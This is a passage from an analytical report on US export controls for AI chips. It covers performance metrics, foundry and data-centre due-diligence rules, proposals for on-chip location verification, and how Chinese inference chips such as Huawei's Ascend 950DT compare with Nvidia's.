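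Memory bandwidth is the obvious addition to TPP, and the January rule already uses it in part. A laboratory can measure it with a short program. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of the H100 and H200, measured it by streaming 80 gigabytes of data through each GPU. The paper notes that little more than 4 gigabytes would have been enough to make memory the limit, so the test requires few resources.

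A bandwidth limit has its own loopholes. A maker can move parameters into SRAM, or slow the memory in firmware, hoping the buyer will reverse the change. A buyer can also get more out of the same bandwidth by using larger batches or guessing upcoming tokens. These methods reduce speed or take software effort, so the limit would still restrict the buyer.

A single score could combine several measures. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes one for metering computing capacity, not for export control. It gives peak arithmetic an initial weight of 35 per cent, memory bandwidth 25, memory capacity 20, connections between chips 15 and energy efficiency 5. If the score were a weighted average of each chip's ratios to an H100, the H200 would score about 1.26, which seems reasonable.

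Such a score can overrate the LPU. Its SRAM has 47 times the bandwidth of an H100's HBM, so with a weight of one quarter, bandwidth alone would add nearly 12 points, even though the SRAM holds only half a gigabyte. Multiplying the weighted ratios together would solve this, because the tiny capacity would cancel the gain in bandwidth. But chipmakers would then lobby over the weights, and they could improve whichever feature adds most to a chip's usefulness and least to its score.

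The most direct measure would be tokens per second on a reference model, which public benchmarks already report. It would capture memory, arithmetic and connections together. But companies normally enter benchmarks to get a high score, while an exporter seeking a licence would want a low one and could submit poorly tuned software for the customer to improve after delivery. The gain could be large, since software updates sped up the GB300 by up to 2.7 times. To get a fair score, a laboratory would have to write its own optimised software for every chip.

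The regulator would also have to choose the model and the reply speed. Per chip, the GB300 outperforms Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput but does worse when users want fast replies. An LPU rack does very well on a model that fits in its memory but can't run a much larger one by itself. The HC1 would score zero on any reference model except its own.

Deliberately bad software can't lower an inference performance score that is calculated from a chip's specifications. Epoch AI's index is calculated this way. It rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, while by TPP one GB300 equals 3.8 H200s. By Epoch's index, 12 million TPP of GB300s could serve about twice as many agents as 12 million TPP of H200s. However, real chips can fall well short of their calculated scores.

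TPP remains attractive because an exporter can calculate it from a datasheet, a laboratory can check it, and software updates don't change it. It also tracks performance on prefill and most training work better than performance on decode. A separate limit on memory, extended to cover chips that hold their parameters in SRAM, would therefore probably be more workable than replacing TPP with a token test.

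## Does a wider range of chip makers make compute harder to track?

A cap such as 12 million TPP works only if someone knows which chips a data centre holds and who is using them. That gets harder as more companies make AI chips, because each keeps its own sales records and writes its own software. But almost all of these companies depend on the same few factories. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required those factories, and data centres that rent out computing power, to do more of the checking.

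### Why one dominant seller helps

Nvidia ships about three fifths of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's count, so its order book shows where most of the world's AI chips go first. Its dominance also gives suppliers of its GPUs leverage over buyers. In late November 2026, suppliers warned neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, that they would get no more Nvidia GPUs if Chinese companies rented any of their capacity, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Провайдеры, сдающие мощности Китаю, останутся без чипов Nvidia* (2026). US rules permit some of this renting, so the suppliers were demanding more than the law does. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia has little choice but to agree, while one with a good offer from another chip maker might refuse.

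Chips that a company designs for itself leave fewer records. Google orders its TPUs through Broadcom and installs most of them in its own data centres, so outsiders have no open sales to count. Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts and analysts' figures instead. Its estimate for July to September 2026 is two million H100-equivalents, but with its usual margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 million.

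Each maker also writes its own firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. An inspector would therefore need separate tools to read the identity of an Nvidia GPU, a TPU and a Cerebras wafer.

Still, having one main seller hasn't made tracking reliable. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes suspicions that $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through the company Megaspeed, and cites unnamed sources who put the total smuggled at 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. If each matched an H100, they would equal about 7 per cent of all AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. Their estimate may be far off, but even a tenth of that number would be a large tracking failure in a market with one dominant seller.

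### Few factories behind many chips

Most companies that design rival chips send the designs to a foundry for manufacturing. The foundry or a specialist packaging company then mounts the finished silicon, with any HBM, in a package that fits on a circuit board. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM sold outside China.

| Chip | Foundry | Needs HBM? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs | TSMC | Yes |
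| Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium | TSMC | Yes |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | TSMC | Yes |
| Cerebras's WSE-3 | TSMC | No |
| Taalas's HC1 | TSMC | No |
| Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU | Samsung | No |

A government that can get TSMC and Samsung to check their customers can therefore cover every chip in the table, including those that are never sold. A new designer gives the foundries another customer to check but doesn't add a factory.

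Controls on memory makers would not affect chips designed without HBM, but these chips depend more on the foundry. A TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Matching that in SRAM would take 576 Groq 3 LPUs, each of which needs its own advanced silicon. Cerebras also avoids the packaging step that joins HBM to a processor, but each system it sells needs a whole wafer from TSMC. So inference chips that avoid the memory bottleneck are, if anything, easier to control at the foundry.

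### What foundries have to presume

Before 2025 a foundry had little reason to doubt a customer's description of a chip, and front companies obtained restricted chips from TSMC by misstating what they were. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume, until shown otherwise, that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip under entry 3A090.a, the stricter of the two categories for AI processors. The presumption covers logic chips from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below. Node names are labels for generations of manufacturing and no longer match any measurement on the chip. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the presumption also covers chips with non-planar transistors, the raised type that replaced flat ones.

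The 2025 rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, withdrew two of them from designers in certain countries. The table shows how the rules apply to a designer in China.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they vouch for | Open to a Chinese designer now? |
|---|---|---|
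| A designer with approved or authorized status | The chip's TPP or performance density | Only if BIS has approved the designer |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and other embargoed countries | The number of transistors | No |
| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The number of transistors | No |

BIS based its limit on transistor count because a packager can estimate that from the chip's size and manufacturing process, but would have to run the chip to check its peak speed. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion.

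The withdrawal applies to designers that are based in, or have an ultimate parent company in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which BIS uses for countries of concern. D:5 covers 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The withdrawal also applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review (2026) notes that a foundry must check location and parent separately, so a Chinese company's European subsidiary fails the test, and so does a European company's Chinese subsidiary. A further provision requires a licence for any 3A090.a chip whose designer has neither status, wherever the chip is going.

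To become an approved designer, a company must apply to BIS, which approves it if it judges the company unlikely to divert chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the easier terms for authorized designers. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally, have no base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about their business, which it passes to BIS.

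Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers eventually have to apply for approval, and they can stay authorized for only 180 days after applying. In April 2026, BIS moved the application deadline to 31 December (BIS, 2026). If that deadline holds, many designers of advanced chips will have filed with BIS by early 2027. That would give the US government something close to a register of them, which would help it keep track of a growing number of chip makers.

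Israeli designers can't use the easier terms because Israel isn't in the groups of allies that qualify. Holland & Knight warns that they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. They can't use the transistor-count alternatives either, because Israel is in Country Group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise missile-technology concerns. Israel has a large chip-design industry and close security ties to the United States, so their exclusion may be an unintended result of BIS reusing existing country lists. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

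### Held shipments, and the objection about phones

TSMC acted within days. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the company will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and smaller unless customers obtain US licences. That leaves Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC has said only that it is aware of the rules and will comply where they apply.

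The Financial Times reported, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, that TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers they would stop shipping certain chips, including some for consumer electronics, while the companies applied for licences. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include Baidu's AI-chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had stopped any of their orders.

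Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also put some non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their paperwork. A source told the newspaper that the rule's scope is "far beyond only chips for data centers" and covers processors for phones and self-driving cars. The source expected start-ups in many Asian countries to suffer. Tom's Hardware notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and are also used to make chips for televisions. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that nobody has said how many shipments TSMC held or for how long.

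The objection is partly right. The presumption dates from January 2025 and already covered phone chips, but a foundry could clear one by counting its transistors. Foundries can no longer do this for Chinese designers, so even a modest phone processor needs the same licence as an AI chip. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licences for phone chips, but with considerable delays. BIS could reduce the harm by again letting foundries clear small chips without HBM by transistor count, though this could also clear small inference chips.

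In practice, control at the foundry means that two companies can block chips from dozens of designers within a week, but they can't easily tell which of those chips are for AI.

### Old processes and small chips

Groq's first LPU shows how a transistor count can miss a chip that needs an export licence. GlobalFoundries made it at 14 nanometres, with about 27 billion transistors and no HBM, so a packager could have truthfully attested to fewer than 30 billion. Yet Groq rated it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000, above the control threshold of 4,800. An exporter who calculated its TPP would have found that the chip needed a licence. The gap in the transistor count remains for designers outside the listed countries.

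The presumption does not apply to chips made at 28 nanometres. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was an inference chip made on that process without HBM. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 736, so about 21 of them would match the arithmetic speed of one H200. A company could build a modern version and expand it to the largest size a standard machine can print, which would raise its TPP to about 1,800. At that size its performance density would be around 2.2, too low for any of the controls to apply.

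The data centre's total also excludes uncontrolled chips, since it includes only advanced chips and listed equipment, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A hall full of chips just below the thresholds would therefore add nothing to the total, however many tokens they produced. This matters more for inference than for training, as the example of the hypothetical decode chip with a TPP of 2,390 showed.

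Avoiding the foundry check with older circuits is expensive because they use more energy per operation and take up more silicon, so the same work needs more chips, boards and electricity. The check will miss some inference capacity, but that capacity will be less efficient than the capacity it covers.

### Who is renting the chips

The rule's best-known part concerns data centres. Companies in China that couldn't buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop these "remote computing arrangements" from getting round existing limits. Anyone who sells or transfers controlled chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The limit is the same whether the chips come from Nvidia, Google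 or a start-up.

The limit equals 758 H100s or H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks stay under the limit and five exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

An exporter selling to a data centre must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which must cover direct and indirect ownership, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know about the prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before the sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to that information.

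The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre starts out serving European banks and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions.

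Capacity in "linked data centers" counts together, including sites linked only by a digital network that work as a single pool. Sites without such links appear to count separately. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unrelated data centres, for a total of 7,000, with no single operator over the limit. Training a large model across ten unconnected sites would be very difficult, but inference would be easy, because each request runs independently and the customer's own software could send it to whichever site was free. BIS might argue that this software is a link. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up capacity to be a key subject for public comments.

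The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. Google's, Amazon's or OpenAI's own chips in an American building therefore trigger none of these checks, even if a Chinese company rents them. American operators have no exemption abroad, so the same chips in a Google data centre in Europe would be covered.

The BIS rule also now requires a licence for controlled chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. (Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's own summary does not mention.) For exempt shipments, the supplier must report every month who received which product, how many units they received, and the TPP of each. According to National Law Review, the reports must also name the ultimate destination and the parties' parent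 companies. For these five countries, BIS will therefore have shipment records in one format for every maker, including those whose sales Epoch AI can only estimate.

It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. It had long advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It now maintains that a control from October 2023 already covered foreign data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to gain authority over remote access, and that the bill hasn't become law. A court might see that as a sign that BIS lacked the authority. If a court struck down the data-centre provisions,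 the foundry checks would still have an older and firmer legal basis, because they concern physical goods.

### Could the chips report on themselves?

All these checks depend on paperwork, which smugglers can forge. Some researchers and legislators therefore want chips that can verify their location, stop working without authorization, or report how much computation they have done. Parts of the technology exist, but no government yet relies on it to enforce export rules.

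| Mechanism | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Optional Nvidia software that can estimate where a GPU is | A duty to answer checks, for every maker's chips |
| Licensing by firmware | Locks that chip makers put on their own products | A licence that a government could refuse to renew |
| Secure reporting | Chips that can prove their identity and firmware version | Signed records of use, sent to a regulator |

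A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip look further away.

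The check has two weak points. First, someone who extracts a chip's secret key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and use that computer to respond in place of the chip in China. Extracting the key should be hard if it never leaves the chip, but doing so would be worth a lot of money to a smuggling ring. Second, a smuggled chip can stay offline, so the check only works if owners have to respond regularly and regulators investigate those who don't. Even then, it would show which chips are missing but not where they are.

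Nvidia has the most complete tools for verifying chips. Its data-centre GPUs since the H100 carry a unique key and can prove to an outsider that they are genuine and run approved firmware. In December 2025 the company said it was building software for operators to monitor their GPUs, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a GPU's location from the time taken to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, so it can help honest operators prove compliance but is of almost no use against smugglers.

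Firmware licensing would go further by requiring a chip to have a fresh signed permit every few months, or after a set amount of work. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop. Chip makers already use similar locks for commercial reasons. Intel has sold server processors with some circuits switched off until the buyer pays to activate them. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming GPUs, the RTX 3060, could mine cryptocurrency, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. People trying to break a lock on AI chips would be better funded than cryptocurrency miners. A fault in the lock, or a stolen signing key, could also shut down lawful data centres.

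Such locks can also drive away customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. A buyer with several suppliers could prefer one whose chips cannot be controlled remotely, so the locks are harder to introduce one maker at a time.

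With secure reporting, a chip would count its operations, sign the total and send it out at intervals, so that a regulator could see how much work it had done. These reports could reveal that a supposedly idle rack was busy, but a regulator couldn't enforce the 12 million TPP limit with them alone, because only the data centre's customer records show who is paying for each request.

### What it would take across many makers

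A tracking system that covered only Nvidia would miss nearly two fifths of the computing power that Epoch AI counts, and more if buyers switched to untracked chips. Covering the rest would require a common format for the signed messages, a register that matches each chip's key to its declared location, and someone to audit each maker's firmware for ways to bypass the check.

The foundries could help here too. Every chip needs a key, and the natural time to assign it is during manufacture or testing, while the chip is still with one of a few companies. TSMC or its packaging partners could record each key in the register before the chip left the factory. They would know how many chips they had made for Google or OpenAI, so neither company could leave some out of the register.

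The costs would weigh more heavily on small chip makers. Suppose the firmware, secure circuits and servers required 50 engineers at $1 million a year each. That $50 million would be about 0.01 per cent of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its mid-2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. A shared open design would lower the cost, but a flaw in it would affect everyone who used it.

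Chips that a company designs for its own use are harder to monitor. Google writes its TPUs' firmware, runs the data centres and would normally hold the signing keys, so a signed report from a TPU would prove little to a regulator who didn't already trust Google. An outside body would have to hold some of the keys or inspect the firmware. This is less of a problem with Nvidia's chips because its customers have different interests from its own. The millions of chips already in use are also hard to monitor. Some could gain location checks through a software update, but their owners would have to install it, and older chips may lack a protected key.

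The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. As introduced, the Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export, and requires exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. It also orders a study of stronger mechanisms. It covers chips by class, not by maker, so it would apply to a TPU or an LPU as much as to a GPU. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification, but according to law firms' summaries, the main changes in the November 2026 rule require records, licences and attestations, and no mechanism inside the chip. If neither bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January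 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

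## Would efficient inference chips weaken controls on China?

An inference chip can weaken export controls if it stays under their limits on arithmetic performance and still serves models well. Nvidia sold such a chip, the H20, in China for about a year. Huawei now makes comparable chips, so the effect of the controls depends less on what the United States sells than on how many chips China can make. Energy efficiency matters less in China than in the United States, because China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to use it.

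### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 thresholds. It peaks at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, about 85 per cent below the H100's roughly 15,800. But it has more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes of HBM at 4 terabytes per second against 80 gigabytes at 3.35.

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 for inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same proportion, so the figure probably describes decode with small batches. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 can read the parameters 57 times per second and an H100 48 times. But the H20 needs nearly a millisecond of arithmetic for each user's token, so the H100 becomes faster when about 22 users are batched together. In prefill the H100 is almost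 seven times as fast. Long conversations help the H20 because each user's cache adds memory traffic.

Later that month Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get a licence before shipping the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The order came in a letter to the company, so the published thresholds didn't change.

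In July the US government reversed course and said it would grant licences, and in August officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s inside China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. China later blocked imports of the chip, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

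President Trump approved the stronger H200 for China in December 2025, and it fits the January 2026 criteria. Beijing gave its approval in March, but by late April Nvidia had shipped none because the two governments disagreed over the conditions. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation) to China between August and October. That was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from AI chips in Chinese data centres.

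### Ban it or sell it

The case for banning the H20 rested mainly on quantity. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million of them for $16 billion, which the Institute for Progress said would more than double China's stock. That many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s by TPP but 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. All the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have the combined bandwidth of roughly 1.15 million H100s. For decode, the orders for the H20, which the thresholds allowed, would therefore have been worth more than Huawei's expected 2026 output.

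The Institute for Progress added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 used factory capacity that could have made an H100 for an American buyer. It also expected the buyers to link the chips into supercomputers, which a separate US rule forbids. To stay under that rule's limit, they would have had to spread the $16 billion order over about 500 data centres. This was possible because inference can run on scattered sites, but it would have been unusual for an order of that size.

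The first of two arguments for selling was that the revenue pays for Nvidia's next designs. The $16 billion was about an eighth of Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year, so the argument had some force then. It is much weaker now that other customers buy over $100 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter.

The second part was software. If Chinese developers write for CUDA, they stay dependent on American chips and Huawei loses their help in improving its own tools. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave this reason when H20 sales were about to resume. Later events seem to support it. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba hurried to order those chips after the model's release in April 2026.

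But Beijing wanted that shift anyway. It blocked the H20, and according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, regulators told new data-centre projects with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. A larger supply of H20s seems unlikely to have kept developers on CUDA against their government's wishes.

Huawei also can't meet existing demand, so American chips sold today would mostly add to China's supply and displace few of Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at a guessed price of $30,000 each.

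The software argument is stronger over the long term. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Each lab that has to use Huawei's software, CANN, finds faults that Huawei can then fix. So controls probably gain time now but lead to a better competitor later, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how valuable a lead of a few years is.

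### The reported Groq chip

In March 2026 Reuters cited two unnamed sources as saying that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for China (carried by The Standard as *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (2026)). TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) added that, according to one source, Nvidia had not weakened the chip for the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the Reuters story "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). Nvidia's later statements about China do not suggest that such a product exists.

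The idea is still worth taking seriously because a Groq chip needs no HBM, the component China is shortest of. A Chinese operator could pair Groq chips with Huawei's, as Nvidia pairs them with its own GPUs, and free the Huawei chips' HBM for caches. But it would be difficult to make two rival companies' hardware work together on every token, and the current Groq chip would need an export licence.

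### Huawei's Ascend 950

Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions built around the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, is for prefill. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of the year, has faster memory for decode.

| Chip | 8-bit operations, trillions per second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
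| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,980 | 141 | 4.8 |

The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its computing power. On paper, China now has a better inference chip than the H20, whose export Washington debated in 2025.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that 950DTs were handling large volumes of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it released the software it uses to run them. *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens per second. It also reports that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

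That was 37 per cent of what an unnamed rival chip earned. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as an Nvidia Blackwell GPU and gives the rest of the comparison.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a percentage of the Blackwell GPU |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 17 |
| Decode speed per chip | about 30 |
| Prefill speed per chip | 33 |
| Revenue per hour | 37 |
| Memory bandwidth | 50 |

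The Huawei chip performs about twice as well when serving models as its peak arithmetic speed implies, so a count based on TPP understates what these chips add to China's inference capacity. Even in prefill, which should depend on arithmetic speed, it reached a third of the Nvidia chip's speed, perhaps because DeepSeek had tuned its software closely to Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek made these measurements itself and published neither the chips' price nor their energy use, so nobody can calculate the cost or joules per token.

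Much of the improvement came from software. According to TecnoAndroid, DeepSeek raised decode output from 2,469 tokens per second per chip to about 6,800, partly by spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. For an operator that can't buy more chips, this 2.75-fold gain is like getting 1.75 more chips for each one it owns.

The difficulty is making enough chips. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, for inference only. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 of them in 2026, including 80,000 that depend on smuggled HBM, so DeepSeek's plan would take about half of the year's output.

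Other Chinese companies make inference chips. Chinese chips were already running popular models by October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production, and ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* says that DeepSeek is designing its own chip. These designs add variety but not much capacity, because their makers compete with Huawei for the same Chinese-made HBM.

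### Could China avoid HBM?

Huawei already makes a chip for prefill, the 950PR, whose memory Epoch AI thinks is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. The Chinese company CXMT can make LPDDR in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which 750,000 will be 950PRs. The 950PR is slow at decode, but at 1.6 terabytes per second it could read the 70-billion-parameter model about 23 times a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot whose replies people read, though poor for agents.

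Replacing HBM with SRAM would take far more silicon. Groq's first chip is a fair guide to what China could make at home, since GlobalFoundries produced it on a 14-nanometre process. It had 230 megabytes of SRAM on about 725 square millimetres. Storing the parameters of Kimi K2.6, which take up 500 gigabytes, would require nearly 2,200 such chips, or about 30 wafers if every chip worked. Four 950DTs could hold the same parameters, and their processors together take up roughly a twentieth of a wafer.

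The SRAM chips would read the parameters thousands of times faster, so a very busy service could share the chips among many users. The service would still need to store the users' caches, which are large at nearly 100,000 tokens per request. A designer could put the caches in LPDDR and accept slower replies.

Building a model's parameters into the circuitry takes less silicon. At the density of Taalas's HC1, a trillion parameters would fit on about 125 chips, or two wafers, but the cache problem would remain.

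Any of these chips would have to come from SMIC, China's leading foundry, now that US rules have tightened access to TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025, and found that it gave only a small share to Huawei's AI chips because phone processors were better business. SMIC could give them a larger share if the government insisted. But its yields are poor. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90 per cent at TSMC.

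So designs without HBM could raise China's inference output by using logic capacity, which is less scarce than memory. Epoch AI finds no sign that Huawei plans more such chips up to 2029. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, or 3.2 per cent as much memory bandwidth. Smuggling could help, but even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

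### Scarce chips and scarce power

Huang argued in a 2026 podcast interview that poor efficiency needn't hold China back, asking why it couldn't link four or ten times as many chips, since "energy's free". *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes the interview and responds that China makes worse chips and fewer of them, so it has no surplus to link.

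Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates both points. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips are inside. Its estimate is about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

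Inefficient chips explain part of the gap. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as China's. With those chips and the same power, Horinger would reach about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 18 per cent of Colossus 2. The rest of the gap, a factor of nearly six, comes from the site's smaller size.

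A lack of power doesn't seem to keep such sites small. Horinger's chips need about 1.5 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them. At that rate, all 2.3 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025 and 2026 would draw around 3.5 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's data centres can already supply over 24 gigawatts, though other work uses much of that.

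New sites go up quickly too. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the first 120 megawatts of one site took less than a year to build, at about a fifth of the American cost. ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* says that overbuilding has left many Chinese data centres idle. Everlyn and colleagues call the idea that they stand empty a lazy assumption, but they don't suggest a shortage of sites either.

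American operators, by contrast, face a power shortage. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028.

Saving energy is therefore worth much more in the United States than in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is probably more than Huawei pays, a year's electricity would cost about $120 million. A new chip that used half the energy but was no faster would save about $60 million a year and produce no extra tokens. In an American data centre that had run out of power, the same chip could double the output.

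Which of two chips is better can depend on whether the buyer is short of power or short of chips. In OpenAI's peak-throughput tests on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño had higher throughput than Nvidia's GB300 per kilowatt but lower throughput per chip. An American company short of power would therefore prefer Jalapeño, while a Chinese company allowed a fixed number of chips would do better with the GB300. Policymakers who want export controls to limit China's inference should give tokens per chip and tokens per gigabyte of HBM much more weight than tokens per watt.

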